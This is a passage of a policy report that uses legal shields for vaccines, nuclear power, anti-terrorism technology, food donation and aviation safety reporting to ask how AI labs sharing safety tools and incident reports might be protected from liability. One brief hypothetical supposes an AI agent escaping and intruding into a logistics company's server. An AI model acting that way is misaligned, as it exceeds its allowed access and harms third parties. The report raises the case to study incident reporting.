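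Lawsuits over DTP fell sharply after the act, and manufacturers continued to supply childhood vaccines. This suggests the law stabilized the market, though it did not make supply secure. Between 2000 and 2002, shortages affected vaccines against eight of the eleven diseases that routine childhood vaccination then covered. The causes included production problems, which a liability shield does not fix, and a company's decision to leave part of the market, which a shield may not prevent if the product earns too little.

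In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the 1986 act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Plaintiffs can still allege a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. The case concerned Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures after a DTP dose in 1992, when she was six months old. After the compensation program rejected her claim, her parents sued, arguing that Lederle, which Wyeth later owned, should have switched to a safer design. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that Congress had left design improvements to regulators and had given injured people the fund instead of design claims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers kept up with scientific advances.

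The 1986 act also requires health care providers and manufacturers to report certain injuries that follow vaccination. These reports go into the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a national database that opened in 1990 and that anyone can search. Congress got this shared safety resource by requiring reports from the industry it was protecting from liability, rather than relying on firms to volunteer them.

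### Smallpox, 2003

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials feared that terrorists might release smallpox. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate up to about 500,000 health workers, then as many as 10 million health and emergency workers. Congress again made the federal government the defendant, and the shield took effect on January 24, 2003, the day civilian vaccination began.

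This time, an injured person generally had to prove negligence. A nurse who became seriously ill from a properly made and administered vaccine might get nothing under the federal law, and workers' compensation varied by state. Unions and nurses' groups asked for a no-fault fund, and Congress created one on April 30, three months into the campaign.

Fewer than 40,000 civilians took the vaccine, under 8% of the first target. The lack of a fund probably contributed, but workers had other reasons to refuse. Nobody had caught smallpox since 1978, while the vaccine's side effects were well known and could spread to patients through contact. In March, health officials reported heart problems, including some deaths, among recently vaccinated people. The threat also seemed less urgent after troops invaded Iraq and found no smallpox weapons. Most volunteers had come forward before the fund existed.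 Its creation did not revive the campaign, but this is weak evidence of how much the fund mattered, because the other worries had grown by then. Still, the campaign showed that protecting manufacturers and hospitals does not persuade the people who bear the medical risk.

### The PREP Act, step by step

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 abolishes most claims, whereas the 1976 and 2003 shields moved them from the manufacturer to the government. KFF traces the act to fears of bioterrorism and pandemic influenza, and to concern that companies might refuse to make emergency products. The act created a compensation program from the outset, but Congress still had to fund it.

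Immunity begins with a declaration by the Secretary of HHS. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the Secretary must first determine that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency or is at credible risk of becoming one. The declaration specifies the products, the disease, the population, the area and the dates. The Secretary has to consider whether it is desirable to encourage the product's development and use, but does not have to find that fear of lawsuits is deterring anyone. No court can review the decision.

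Declarations vary in scope. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus on the cruise ship *Hondius*, HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) covered only voluntary use of experimental products in people who might have been exposed on the ship and their close contacts. It ran to July 18, plus a month for winding down. The COVID-19 declaration has been far broader. Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025) describes amendments that let veterinarians give COVID-19 vaccines, and one stating that immunity can apply when someone fails to give a product, for example because it is scarce.

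The defendant must also be a **covered person**. Covered persons include manufacturers, distributors, the people who run a vaccination program, and the health professionals who prescribe or administer the product. "Manufacturer" here includes anyone who supplies or licenses a service, research tool or piece of intellectual property used to develop the product. A company that licenses an AI model for designing vaccines might therefore already be immune from claims over injuries that a covered vaccine causes.

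The product must also be a **covered countermeasure**. Most covered countermeasures are drugs, vaccines and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, authorized for emergency use or allowed researchers to test on people. Certain respirators approved by another federal agency also qualify. With few exceptions, a regulator has looked at the product before a patient receives it.

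The injury must have a **causal link** to the product's use, but the statute defines this link very loosely, covering claims for loss "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" that use. Under that wording, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2026 that the city of Pasadena, California, was immune from a claim by a police employee who said that mandatory testing and masks had revealed his unvaccinated status and created a hostile workplace. According to Proskauer Rose's *PREP Act Bars Employee's Challenge To City's COVID-19 Testing And Masking Policy* (2026), the court looked at the type of injury he alleged, not his legal theory.

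If a claim meets these conditions, the plaintiff can overcome the immunity only by proving that **willful misconduct** caused death or serious physical injury. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Willful misconduct means that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness is not enough, so the lab in the earlier example, whose engineers ignored two alerts, would almost certainly keep its immunity.

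Manufacturers and distributors also have a defense when federal health or drug law regulates their conduct. That conduct can count as willful misconduct only if the government has taken enforcement action over it and obtained a remedy such as a conviction, a payment or a recall. Program planners and health professionals have a defense if they followed the Secretary's guidance and reported relevant information about a serious injury or death to the health authorities within seven days of discovering it.

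The plaintiff can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where three judges first consider whether to dismiss the case. The complaint must include medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the patient. The plaintiff cannot begin discovery until the defendant has had a chance to seek dismissal and the court has ruled. The plaintiff therefore has to describe intentional wrongdoing in detail before seeing any of the defendant's internal documents.

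The act also overrides conflicting state law. State legislatures cannot restore claims Congress has barred, and HHS has used the same power to let pharmacists give vaccines that state law did not allow them to give.

### A broken promise to a trial participant

Brianne Dressen joined AstraZeneca's American COVID-19 vaccine trial in November 2020. The consent form promised that the company would pay reasonable costs of treating injuries that the vaccine caused. It also warned that a federal order might limit her right to sue. She suffered debilitating injuries after her injection. AstraZeneca rejected her request for care and compensation, and she sued it for breach of contract.

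In *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, the trial court let the case proceed because it thought the PREP Act covered only torts, which are accidents and other wrongful injuries. The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision on July 23, 2026. Writing for three judges, Hartz (2026) held that the immunity extends to contract claims because the statute protects firms from "all claims for loss". The court also reasoned that Congress knew how to exempt contract claims, since it had done so in a law protecting gun manufacturers less than two months before it passed the PREP Act.

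Dressen argued that the broken promise, not the vaccine, had caused her loss. Hartz reasoned that a loss can have several causes, and that the vaccine counts as one if the loss would not have happened without it. Dressen would have had no medical bills to claim if the injection had not injured her.

Her case now returns to the trial court, which must consider whether a company can waive PREP Act immunity and, if so, whether AstraZeneca's consent form did. Courts also disagree about which claims the act covers. In 2025 North Carolina's supreme court read it as covering only tort claims, in a case about a boy who was vaccinated without consent. Hartz found that reasoning unpersuasive.

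The trial judge had worried that AstraZeneca could escape even its promise to pay participants $125 a visit. Hartz did not decide that point, but thought the result would not be absurd enough to override the statute's wording. The same problem could easily arise with AI. If a lab promised to compensate users of a safety tool, and a legislature later made the lab immune from all claims relating to that tool, the promise might be worthless unless the legislature had expressly preserved contract claims.

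Hartz justified the broad immunity by arguing that nothing would make health companies hesitate faster than the prospect of financial ruin. This is plausible given what happened in 1976, but the COVID-19 vaccines do not prove it, because the federal government also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses. That gave manufacturers a strong reason to proceed regardless of liability law.

### What injured people receive

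People who lose the right to sue under the PREP Act can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP). It can cover unreimbursed medical care and lost income, and pay death benefits, but only after a death or a serious physical injury. Applicants usually have one year from receiving the product to file a claim.

HHS staff, not judges, decide each CICP claim without a hearing, and other HHS staff handle any request for reconsideration. Most products have no table of presumed injuries, so applicants need "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence that the product directly caused the harm. Showing that an illness began soon after a vaccination is not enough.

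Few people have been able to meet these requirements. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), from the HHS agency that runs the program, gives the totals as of June 1, 2026:

| Outcome | All claims | COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Still under or awaiting review | 6,756 | 6,745 |
| Decided | 8,004 | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
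| Paid | 90 | 60 |

HRSA found 1.9% of decided claims eligible. Many illnesses that follow a vaccination have another cause, so the low rate alone does not show that HRSA wrongly refused the other claims. But it denied 5,754 claims, or 73% of all denials, without determining whether the product had caused the injury, because the applicant had missed the deadline or had not submitted the required medical records. It denied another 1,682 because the applicant had not met the standard of proof or had not suffered a covered injury.

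Most payments have also been small. KFF counted 81 paid claims worth just over $13 million, and about three-quarters of them were for less than $10,000. Three payments made up about $10 million of the total. The largest was $5.9 million for a clotting disorder linked to a COVID-19 vaccine.

KFF compares the childhood program's 48% success rate with less than 1% for COVID-19 vaccine claims in the CICP. This slightly overstates the gap because the CICP figure includes undecided claims; the success rate among decided claims is about 1.4%. The two programs also receive different kinds of claims. The childhood program's table now includes shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which are common and relatively easy to prove.

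Part of the difficulty is the number of claims. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reported that the pandemic brought 13,333 claims to a program that had received 491 in its first decade. By June 2024 HRSA had decided only 3,483 claims, according to *COVID-19*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. HRSA has since more than doubled that number. At the same pace, and with no new claims, it would need about three years to clear the backlog. The program depends on money that Congress appropriates, whereas a tax finances the childhood fund.

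HHS plans to make some claims easier to prove. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported in July 2026 that the department would create a table of injuries it presumes were caused by COVID-19 products. The department scheduled a proposed rule for November and public comments until January 2027. The table would help people whose injuries match it, but would not by itself help those who filed too late.

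### The COVID-19 declaration and the effort to repeal the act

Immunity for COVID-19 products took effect in February 2020. The separate public health emergency ended in May 2023, but HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended much of the immunity to December 31, 2029. HHS cited continuing outbreaks, the need to develop and stockpile products, and the convenience of vaccination at pharmacies. Its explanation includes no evidence that manufacturers would stop supplying products without the extension.

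The extension covers licensed COVID-19 vaccines, approved tests, products authorized for emergency use and products supplied under federal agreements. Immunity for some other uses, including most routine childhood vaccinations by pharmacists, expired in 2023. Manufacturers get 12 months after the end date to dispose of remaining stock.

HHS is separately ending the declarations that allow emergency use of unapproved COVID-19 products. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) gives the dates as December 26, 2026 for devices and June 29, 2027 for drugs and biological products, including vaccines. The Vaccine Court's *HHS Secretary Kennedy terminates EUA authorization declarations for certain drugs* explains that a product that obtains ordinary FDA approval generally keeps its PREP Act immunity, while one with no other authorization may lose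 it for future uses.

H.R. 4388, a House bill, would repeal both the immunity and the compensation program. It had not become law by early December 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes legislation, the repeal would apply to pending lawsuits as well as new ones, and would take back any uncommitted money in the compensation fund.

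The bill would let injured people sue again, but some would benefit little. State deadlines for injury suits are often two or three years, so many people hurt in 2021 might now be too late unless a court made an exception, and the compensation program would no longer exist. The bill also shows that firms could lose a shield they have relied on. HHS cannot remove immunity for doses already given by amending a declaration, but Congress can try to do so by repealing the statute. A cautious lawyer advising an AI lab would consider that possibility.

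### Protection across borders: COVAX

An American statute offers little protection to a manufacturer sued in Kenya or Peru. This became important in 2020, when international health organizations, including the World Health Organization and the vaccine alliance Gavi, set up COVAX to supply COVID-19 vaccines worldwide. Manufacturers wanted governments that received doses to indemnify them against claims. COVAX negotiated standard terms, so 92 lower-income economies did not each have to bargain alone.

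In 2021 COVAX added a no-fault compensation program for people in those 92 economies. Donors funded it through a charge of 10 cents a dose. Someone who suffered a permanent impairment after receiving a COVAX vaccine, or the family of someone who died, could apply without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. The payment depended on the severity of the injury and the country's average income. Anyone who accepted it had to give up the right to sue over the injury.

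The plan had a gap where no government was responsible for the recipients. COVAX reserved some doses for refugees and other people whom national programs might miss, and expected aid organizations to distribute them. The aid organizations could not afford to indemnify the manufacturers, and several manufacturers would not supply doses without an indemnity. The same problem would arise sooner with an AI safety tool, because developers in dozens of countries can download it on the day of its release. A national shield would cover only some of the resulting claims, and an indemnity is useful only if the organization that signs it can pay.

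### What could carry over to AI

Medical countermeasures and AI contributions differ in ways that affect almost every part of these shields.

| | Medical countermeasure | Contribution to a shared AI safety resource |
|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | A specific drug, vaccine or device | A report, test, dataset or model, which others may alter |
| Review before use | Usually by the FDA | Often none by a government body |
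| Who faces the risk | Mostly people who receive the product | Anyone a connected system affects, including strangers |
| Typical harm | Physical injury | Financial loss, exposed data or physical injury |
| Proof of cause | Medical records and population studies | Logs, if the company kept them and the victim can get them |
| Basis for a levy | Doses sold | No natural unit, since copies may be free |
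| End of use | Supplier can stop deliveries and recover stock | Downloaded copies may remain in use indefinitely |

Among shared AI safety resources, incident reports and test results are the least like a vaccine, because a lab that shares them mainly needs protection from liability for the act of sharing. Safety tools and models are more like a vaccine, because a firm supplies them to others to reduce a danger, and they can cause harm when they fail.

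Suppose a lab gives away a filter that detects fraud. A bank connects it to a chatbot, loosens the filter's settings and cancels its own fraud checks. The filter misses a scam, and a customer loses $80,000. If a statute copied the PREP Act's wording and covered both the lab and the bank, the customer could probably sue neither. Her loss relates to the use of the filter and would not have happened if the filter had worked, so the bank would escape liability for its own decision to cancel the checks. A fund modeled on the CICP would pay her nothing, because she had no physical injury. Unlike someone who agrees to a vaccination, she may never have known that the filter existed.

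A narrower statute could protect the lab for faults in the version it released and leave the bank responsible for how it used the filter. Even this would give the lab more protection than vaccine manufacturers received in 1986. After *Bruesewitz*, a patient can still sue over a badly made batch, but copies of an AI model are normally identical, so nearly every complaint concerns the model's design or its warnings. A ban on design claims would therefore remove most potential lawsuits.

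The PREP Act's defense for regulated manufacturers would work especially badly for AI because it depends on a regulator watching the product and acting against serious misconduct. If a legislature gave AI firms the same defense but assigned oversight to an agency with few staff or powers, firms would be protected from liability even for deliberate wrongdoing whenever the agency failed to act.

Some procedural features would be easier to adapt. An AI statute could name the exchange, the kinds of contribution and the period it covered, as the Andes virus declaration did for medical products. Protection for a report would have to depend on the date it was shared, because a firm cannot take back a report once competitors have read it. Firms face legal costs even in cases they eventually win, which makes their lawyers cautious. Early dismissal and a right to appeal before trial would reduce those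 costs.

The seven-day reporting rule for health workers is the most useful precedent, because it makes protection depend on sharing safety information. Under a similar rule, a lab that supplied a safety tool would keep its protection only if it warned the exchange and known users within a week of learning about a serious flaw. A lab that runs the tool on its own servers can register users so that it knows whom to warn, and it can also track versions and withdraw the tool if necessary. A lab that publishes the model for anyone to download can post a warning but cannot make sure that everyone running a copy sees it.

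## What do the shields for nuclear power, anti-terrorism technology and donated food show?

Most people who lose the right to sue under the PREP Act receive nothing. Congress has also protected suppliers of nuclear power, anti-terrorism technology and donated food, and it treated injured people differently each time. The Price-Anderson Act caps what nuclear operators owe but requires them to be ready to pay victims billions of dollars. The SAFETY Act protects sellers of security products that pass a government review, and requires those sellers to carry insurance. The Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act protects donors automatically and provides no money for anyone who falls ill.

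### Nuclear power: a cap backed by the whole industry

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies and reactor suppliers would not enter the nuclear business if they faced unlimited liability for an accident. It intended the law to last ten years and has since extended it five times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the government can add new reactors to the scheme until December 31, 2065. Reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate.

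The owner of a reactor takes on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, so victims do not have to work out whether the owner or a supplier was at fault. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defenses. Money for victims then comes from two layers:

- **Primary insurance.** Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium at about $1.5 million per site in 2025.
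- **Industry assessments.** If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this adds $15 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the assessments brings the cap on the industry's liability for one accident to about $16.3 billion. The online federal regulations (eCFR) listed the same amounts per site and per reactor in August 2026.

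The second layer is a promise to pay, and no fund holds the money in advance. An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full assessment would take about six and a half years. Owners must show each year that they could pay, for example with a letter of credit. If an owner defaults, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can pay instead and claim the owner's property. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for damage above the cap, and the act does not specify a source for that money.

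No American accident has reached the second layer. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses to evacuated families. This is good evidence that the first layer can pay quickly after a modest accident, but little evidence of how the system would handle a catastrophe. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

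The cap is much lower for small reactors. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors designed by NuScale would need at most $74 million of insurance and would pay no industry assessment. Total liability would be capped at $560 million, and the federal government would pay for damages above the insurance, up to that cap. A small reactor holds less radioactive material than a large one, which partly justifies the exemption. An AI law that exempted small developers would be harder to defend, because a small company's model can spread as widely as a large company's.

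### How large is the nuclear subsidy?

Without the cap, operators would have to insure against larger losses or bear the risk themselves, so the cap saves them money even if no accident ever happens. The economist Anthony Heyes, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), compares the cap to the government paying a driver's car insurance, which helps the driver whether or not he crashes. The nuclear industry replies that operators pay for their own coverage, which is true up to the cap, but the subsidy comes from not having to cover damage above it.

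Nobody has measured the subsidy reliably. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy To Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, extrapolated from the premiums that operators paid for limited coverage to the price of full coverage. Their estimates ranged up to $33 million per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. Heyes and a co-author later found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance arrangements, and correcting the error cut the estimates by a factor of about ten. Heyes trusts neither the original estimates nor his own, because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a disaster and set their premiums accordingly, and he thinks nobody knows those odds.

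The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies of accident risk instead, at a time when the cap was about $10 billion. It put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The published explanation does not fully support this figure. It describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which works out to an average of $15,000 a year, so the office either left other accidents out of the description or made an error. The office warned against treating the result as precise and added that even a subsidy ten times larger would equal only about 1% of the plant's costs.

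A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the estimated subsidy ranges from less than a hundredth of a cent to about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the low figure is right, removing the cap would barely change the price of nuclear power, although insurers might still refuse to sell the coverage. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 50 even though engineers have studied reactor accidents for decades. A legislature that capped liability for AI disasters would know even less about how large a subsidy it was granting.

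The cap also weakens operators' financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. An operator would lose its plant and much of its reputation, but Heyes argues that these losses would be far smaller than the $100 billion of damage a worst-case accident could cause. The NRC's rules and inspections therefore have to provide some of the incentive that liability would otherwise provide. The government uses a similar combination at its own nuclear sites, where it indemnifies contractors in full but can fine them for safety violations.

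Kierans and colleagues argue that Price-Anderson shows how liability caps can encourage AI labs to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. The nuclear record is weak evidence for this, because reactor owners must follow the NRC's standards to keep their licenses. A cap could encourage AI labs to adopt a standard if the law limited the cap to labs that adopted it, but that would differ from the nuclear scheme.

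Courts also disagree on whether an operator that follows federal safety rules can still be liable. In a Missouri case about exposure to stored radioactive material, a federal appeals court allowed the plaintiffs to rely on state standards of care even if the companies had met federal ones. Three other appeals courts treat compliance with the federal rules as a defense. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to resolve the conflict, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). An AI statute could avoid decades of argument by stating whether compliance with safety rules protects a firm from liability.

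For a shared AI safety tool, the most useful part of Price-Anderson is the industry assessment. Suppose 20 developers use a common safety filter. They jointly buy $100 million of insurance, and each promises up to $50 million more if the filter fails badly. Victims could then collect up to $1.1 billion, and each developer would have a reason to check the others' work. But the bill should go to the firms that use the filter, in proportion to their size or how much they use it. Unlike a reactor owner, a lab that gives away a filter may earn nothing from it, so a possible $50 million bill would be a strong reason to keep the filter to itself.

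### Anti-terrorism technology: protection after a review

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, so that fear of lawsuits would not stop companies from selling products that might prevent or limit an attack. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for each technology. The law defines "technology" to include services, and DHS has approved bomb-sniffing dog teams and the protective design of a San Francisco skyscraper.

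The Department of Homeland Security's *FAQs* describe two main levels of approval and a temporary version for products still on trial:

| Approval | What the seller must show | What the seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-stage designation | The technology is promising but needs more evidence | Protection similar to full designation, usually for at most 36 months, which DHS can end at any time |
| Designation | The technology works, based on operational testing or earlier use | A liability cap, no punitive damages, and lawsuits only in federal court |
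| Certification | It also performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use | A presumption that the seller has a complete defense |

A seller's liability for a designated technology is capped at the amount of liability insurance DHS requires it to carry, which DHS sets case by case. If DHS required $25 million of insurance and victims of an attack proved $100 million in losses, the seller would owe them $25 million. DHS reads the law as allowing only the seller to be sued over the technology's failure, so on that reading the victims could not recover the rest from the seller's suppliers or customers. DHS can withdraw protection from a seller that does not prove it has the insurance. Designation normally lasts five years, but anything the seller deploys in that time stays protected as long as it is in use.

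Certification can reduce the $25 million to zero, because courts must presume that the government contractor defense applies to a certified technology. That defense normally protects companies that build what the federal government ordered. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told DHS (Smart 2019, *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting*), but an honest mistake in the application would not be enough.

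DHS had approved more than 1,000 technologies by the program's fifteenth year, HSToday reported. Some approvals now go to AI products. A bag-screening system that uses AI received designation in 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Biometric Update's *ROC Watch gets new liability protections with DHS DT&E designation* describes a trial-stage approval for another company's surveillance software.

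These numbers show that companies value the protection, but not that they would have withheld their products without it. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security to consider whether a technology would probably go unused without protection. The PREP Act has no such requirement. Yet the department's *Approved Technologies* includes the security program at the Colorado Rockies' baseball stadium, which the team would surely have guarded anyway.

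The list also contains a close parallel to a shared AI safety resource. In November 2024 DHS approved the voluntary standards and guidelines of ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and its process for writing and updating them. An organization that publishes common AI safety tests could seek similar protection if a legislature created a program for it. The existing act would limit the organization's liability only for harm from a terrorist attack.

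### The Las Vegas shooting

On October 1, 2017, Stephen Paddock fired from the 32nd floor of the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into a concert crowd of 22,000. He killed 58 people that night, and more than 850 were injured. He had carried an arsenal up in 21 suitcases over several days. MGM Resorts owned the hotel and the concert grounds. Victims sued, alleging among other things that hotel staff should have noticed him bringing in the weapons. They later withdrew these suits and signaled that they would refile together.

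In July 2018 MGM sued the victims, asking federal courts in seven states to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM had no SAFETY Act approval of its own for the concert, but it had hired a certified company, Contemporary Services Corporation, to provide security. MGM argued that the SAFETY Act allowed claims only against the contractor, because the shooting was an act of terrorism and the victims' claims concerned security at the concert.

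Smart argues that this stretched the law beyond its purpose. Many victims blamed MGM for what happened inside the hotel, where the contractor's concert security was irrelevant. It was also unclear whether the act applied, because DHS had not designated the shooting an act of terrorism. Brian Finch, a lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*, called the case the first test of the act and thought MGM was wrong.

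No court decided the question. MGM announced a settlement in October 2019, and a judge approved it a year later. Of the $800 million total, insurers paid $751 million and MGM paid $49 million without admitting liability, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM then dropped its lawsuits. A law firm wrote on JD Supra at the time that it knew of no other case in which a company had used SAFETY Act certification as a defense. Insurers supplied 94% of the settlement money, which shows how much compensation can depend on insurance. The settlement does not reveal whether the act lowered the amount victims received.

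MGM's argument shows why a law that protects the supplier of an AI safety tool should state that customers, such as the bank in the earlier example that misused a donated fraud filter, remain liable for their own mistakes. The law would also have to define the events that trigger the protection and say who decides whether one has occurred.

A government review like the one DHS runs would be hard to apply to AI. According to its *FAQs*, DHS usually takes up to 30 days to confirm that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, and sellers must report significant changes to the technology. A lab that updates its filter every month would have released several new versions before the first decision. Reviewers could instead approve the lab's process for testing and updating the filter, as with the ASIS standards, though this gives less assurance about any particular version.

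### Donated food: automatic protection for gifts

The Emerson Act of 1996 protects people and businesses that donate apparently wholesome food in good faith to a nonprofit that feeds people in need, and it protects the nonprofit too. It requires no application, review or insurance. Every state already had a law of this kind, but the details varied, which caused problems for national food companies. The Justice Department concluded in 1997 that the federal act overrides state laws that give donors less protection.

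Donors lose protection if their gross negligence or intentional misconduct causes injury or death. The act defines gross negligence as conduct that the donor knew, at the time, was likely to harm someone's health. A supermarket that carelessly donates spoiled chicken is therefore protected unless its manager knew that the chicken had spoiled. In either case, the act does not compensate the person who eats it.

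Lawsuits over donated food appear to be extremely rare. The University of Arkansas School of Law reported in a 2013 legal guide that a thorough search had found no case over harm from donated food and no attempt to get around the act. Such a search would miss claims settled before a suit was filed. The lack of lawsuits also does not prove that nobody was harmed, because people who rely on food banks may be unable to trace an illness to a particular meal or to pay a lawyer. It does not prove that the act deterred lawsuits either, because people may have had little inclination to sue before it passed.

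Many companies still say they are afraid of being sued. In a 2016 survey by the Food Waste Reduction Alliance, an industry group, about a quarter of retailers, around 40% of restaurant companies and close to half of manufacturers cited liability as a barrier to donating. Some may not know the law. Others may have lawyers who are cautious because there have been too few disputes to produce court decisions interpreting it. Liability is also a more respectable reason for throwing food away than the cost of refrigeration, transport and staff, so a company may blame liability (qL in the earlier inequality) when the real obstacle is cost (C).

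Congress amended the act through the Food Donation Improvement Act, which President Biden signed in January 2023. Restaurants, grocers, farmers, schools and certain other donors can now give food directly to people in need without losing protection, as long as it is free. Nonprofits can charge recipients a low price that covers the cost of handling the food. The amendment also required the Department of Agriculture to write regulations explaining the quality and labeling standards donated food must meet. This addresses the lawyers' uncertainty, but the amendment does not fund refrigerated transport.

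The act's rule for imperfect food is the most useful part for AI. A donor can give away food that does not meet every quality or labeling standard if it tells the nonprofit about the defect, and the nonprofit agrees to fix it and knows how. A law on shared safety tools could protect a lab that disclosed its filter's known weaknesses to users who agreed to deal with them. For example, the lab might warn that the filter often misses scams written in Spanish, and a bank might agree to check those messages another way. A lab that hid its test results would lose its protection. The lab's warning would not reach the bank's customers, who could still be harmed.

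### Do volunteers respond to immunity?

The food donation record does not show whether immunity increases giving. The evidence on volunteers is more direct. A volunteer who coaches children or drives elderly patients can be sued for negligence if someone is hurt. American state laws limit this liability to different degrees, and a 1997 federal law added a national minimum level of protection, with some exceptions.

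In *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (2009), Jill Horwitz and Joseph Mead tested whether the threat of liability discourages volunteering. They classified the states' volunteer immunity laws and compared them with survey data on how many people volunteered. Volunteering was more common where the law gave volunteers more protection from negligence claims.

This is what one would expect if immunity encourages people to volunteer, but states also differ in religion, income, education and civic habits. Utah has one of the country's highest rates of volunteering, largely because of its churches. If states with strong traditions of volunteering are also more likely to protect volunteers, immunity and volunteering will be correlated even if the law doesn't affect anyone's decision to volunteer. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. A stronger test would compare how volunteering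 changed in states that changed their law with how it changed over the same period in states that didn't.

The result also doesn't show whether volunteers became less careful or how much injured people lost. It may not apply to AI companies. A volunteer risks personal savings and may have only a vague idea of the law, so reassurance could matter a great deal. A large lab has lawyers and insurance, and it also has to consider what competitors might learn from a tool it gives away.

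## Did legal protection increase safety reporting in aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity?

Safety reporting offers a better test than volunteering, because some reporting systems kept running while their legal protection changed. In aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity, the government makes it less risky for people or companies to share safety information, but an injured person can still sue over the injury itself. These protections are therefore closer to what an AI incident exchange would need than the shields for vaccines and nuclear power are.

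### Aviation: reporting mistakes to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

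The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting program in 1975. Few people used it, partly because the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licenses. In April 1976 NASA, which researches aviation safety but cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which still runs today.

Anyone in aviation can send NASA a report of a hazard or a mistake, including their own. Analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then delete everything that could identify the people involved. They return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped with the date, as a receipt, and NASA normally keeps no copy. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises never to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation forbids the agency to use them in enforcement.

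The FAA may still learn about the mistake in another way, for example from a controller who saw it. It can then investigate and record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's license if:

- the person proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent; and
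- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

People who report accidents or crimes get neither protection. NASA leaves the names on these reports and sends accident reports to the accident investigators and the FAA, and crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA. In the earlier example of the escaped agent, an AI exchange with the same rules would probably treat the intrusion into the logistics company's server as an accident and pass on the lab's name. If the agent had escaped without accessing or changing anything, the lab could have reported it anonymously.

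The waiver covers only FAA penalties. A passenger who breaks an arm in a badly flown landing can still sue the airline, even if the pilot reported the landing to NASA. She probably could not get the pilot's report from NASA if analysts had removed the names, but she could use maintenance logs and question the crew under oath.

### What changed the number of aviation reports?

Aviation safety reporting has grown greatly. The table shows monthly averages calculated from yearly totals in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It also includes a yearly figure from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), an average reported by AINonline (2025), and NASA's latest monthly count.

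| Period | Reports per month |
|---|---|
| First years | About 400 |
| 1997 | About 2,700 |
| 2014 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
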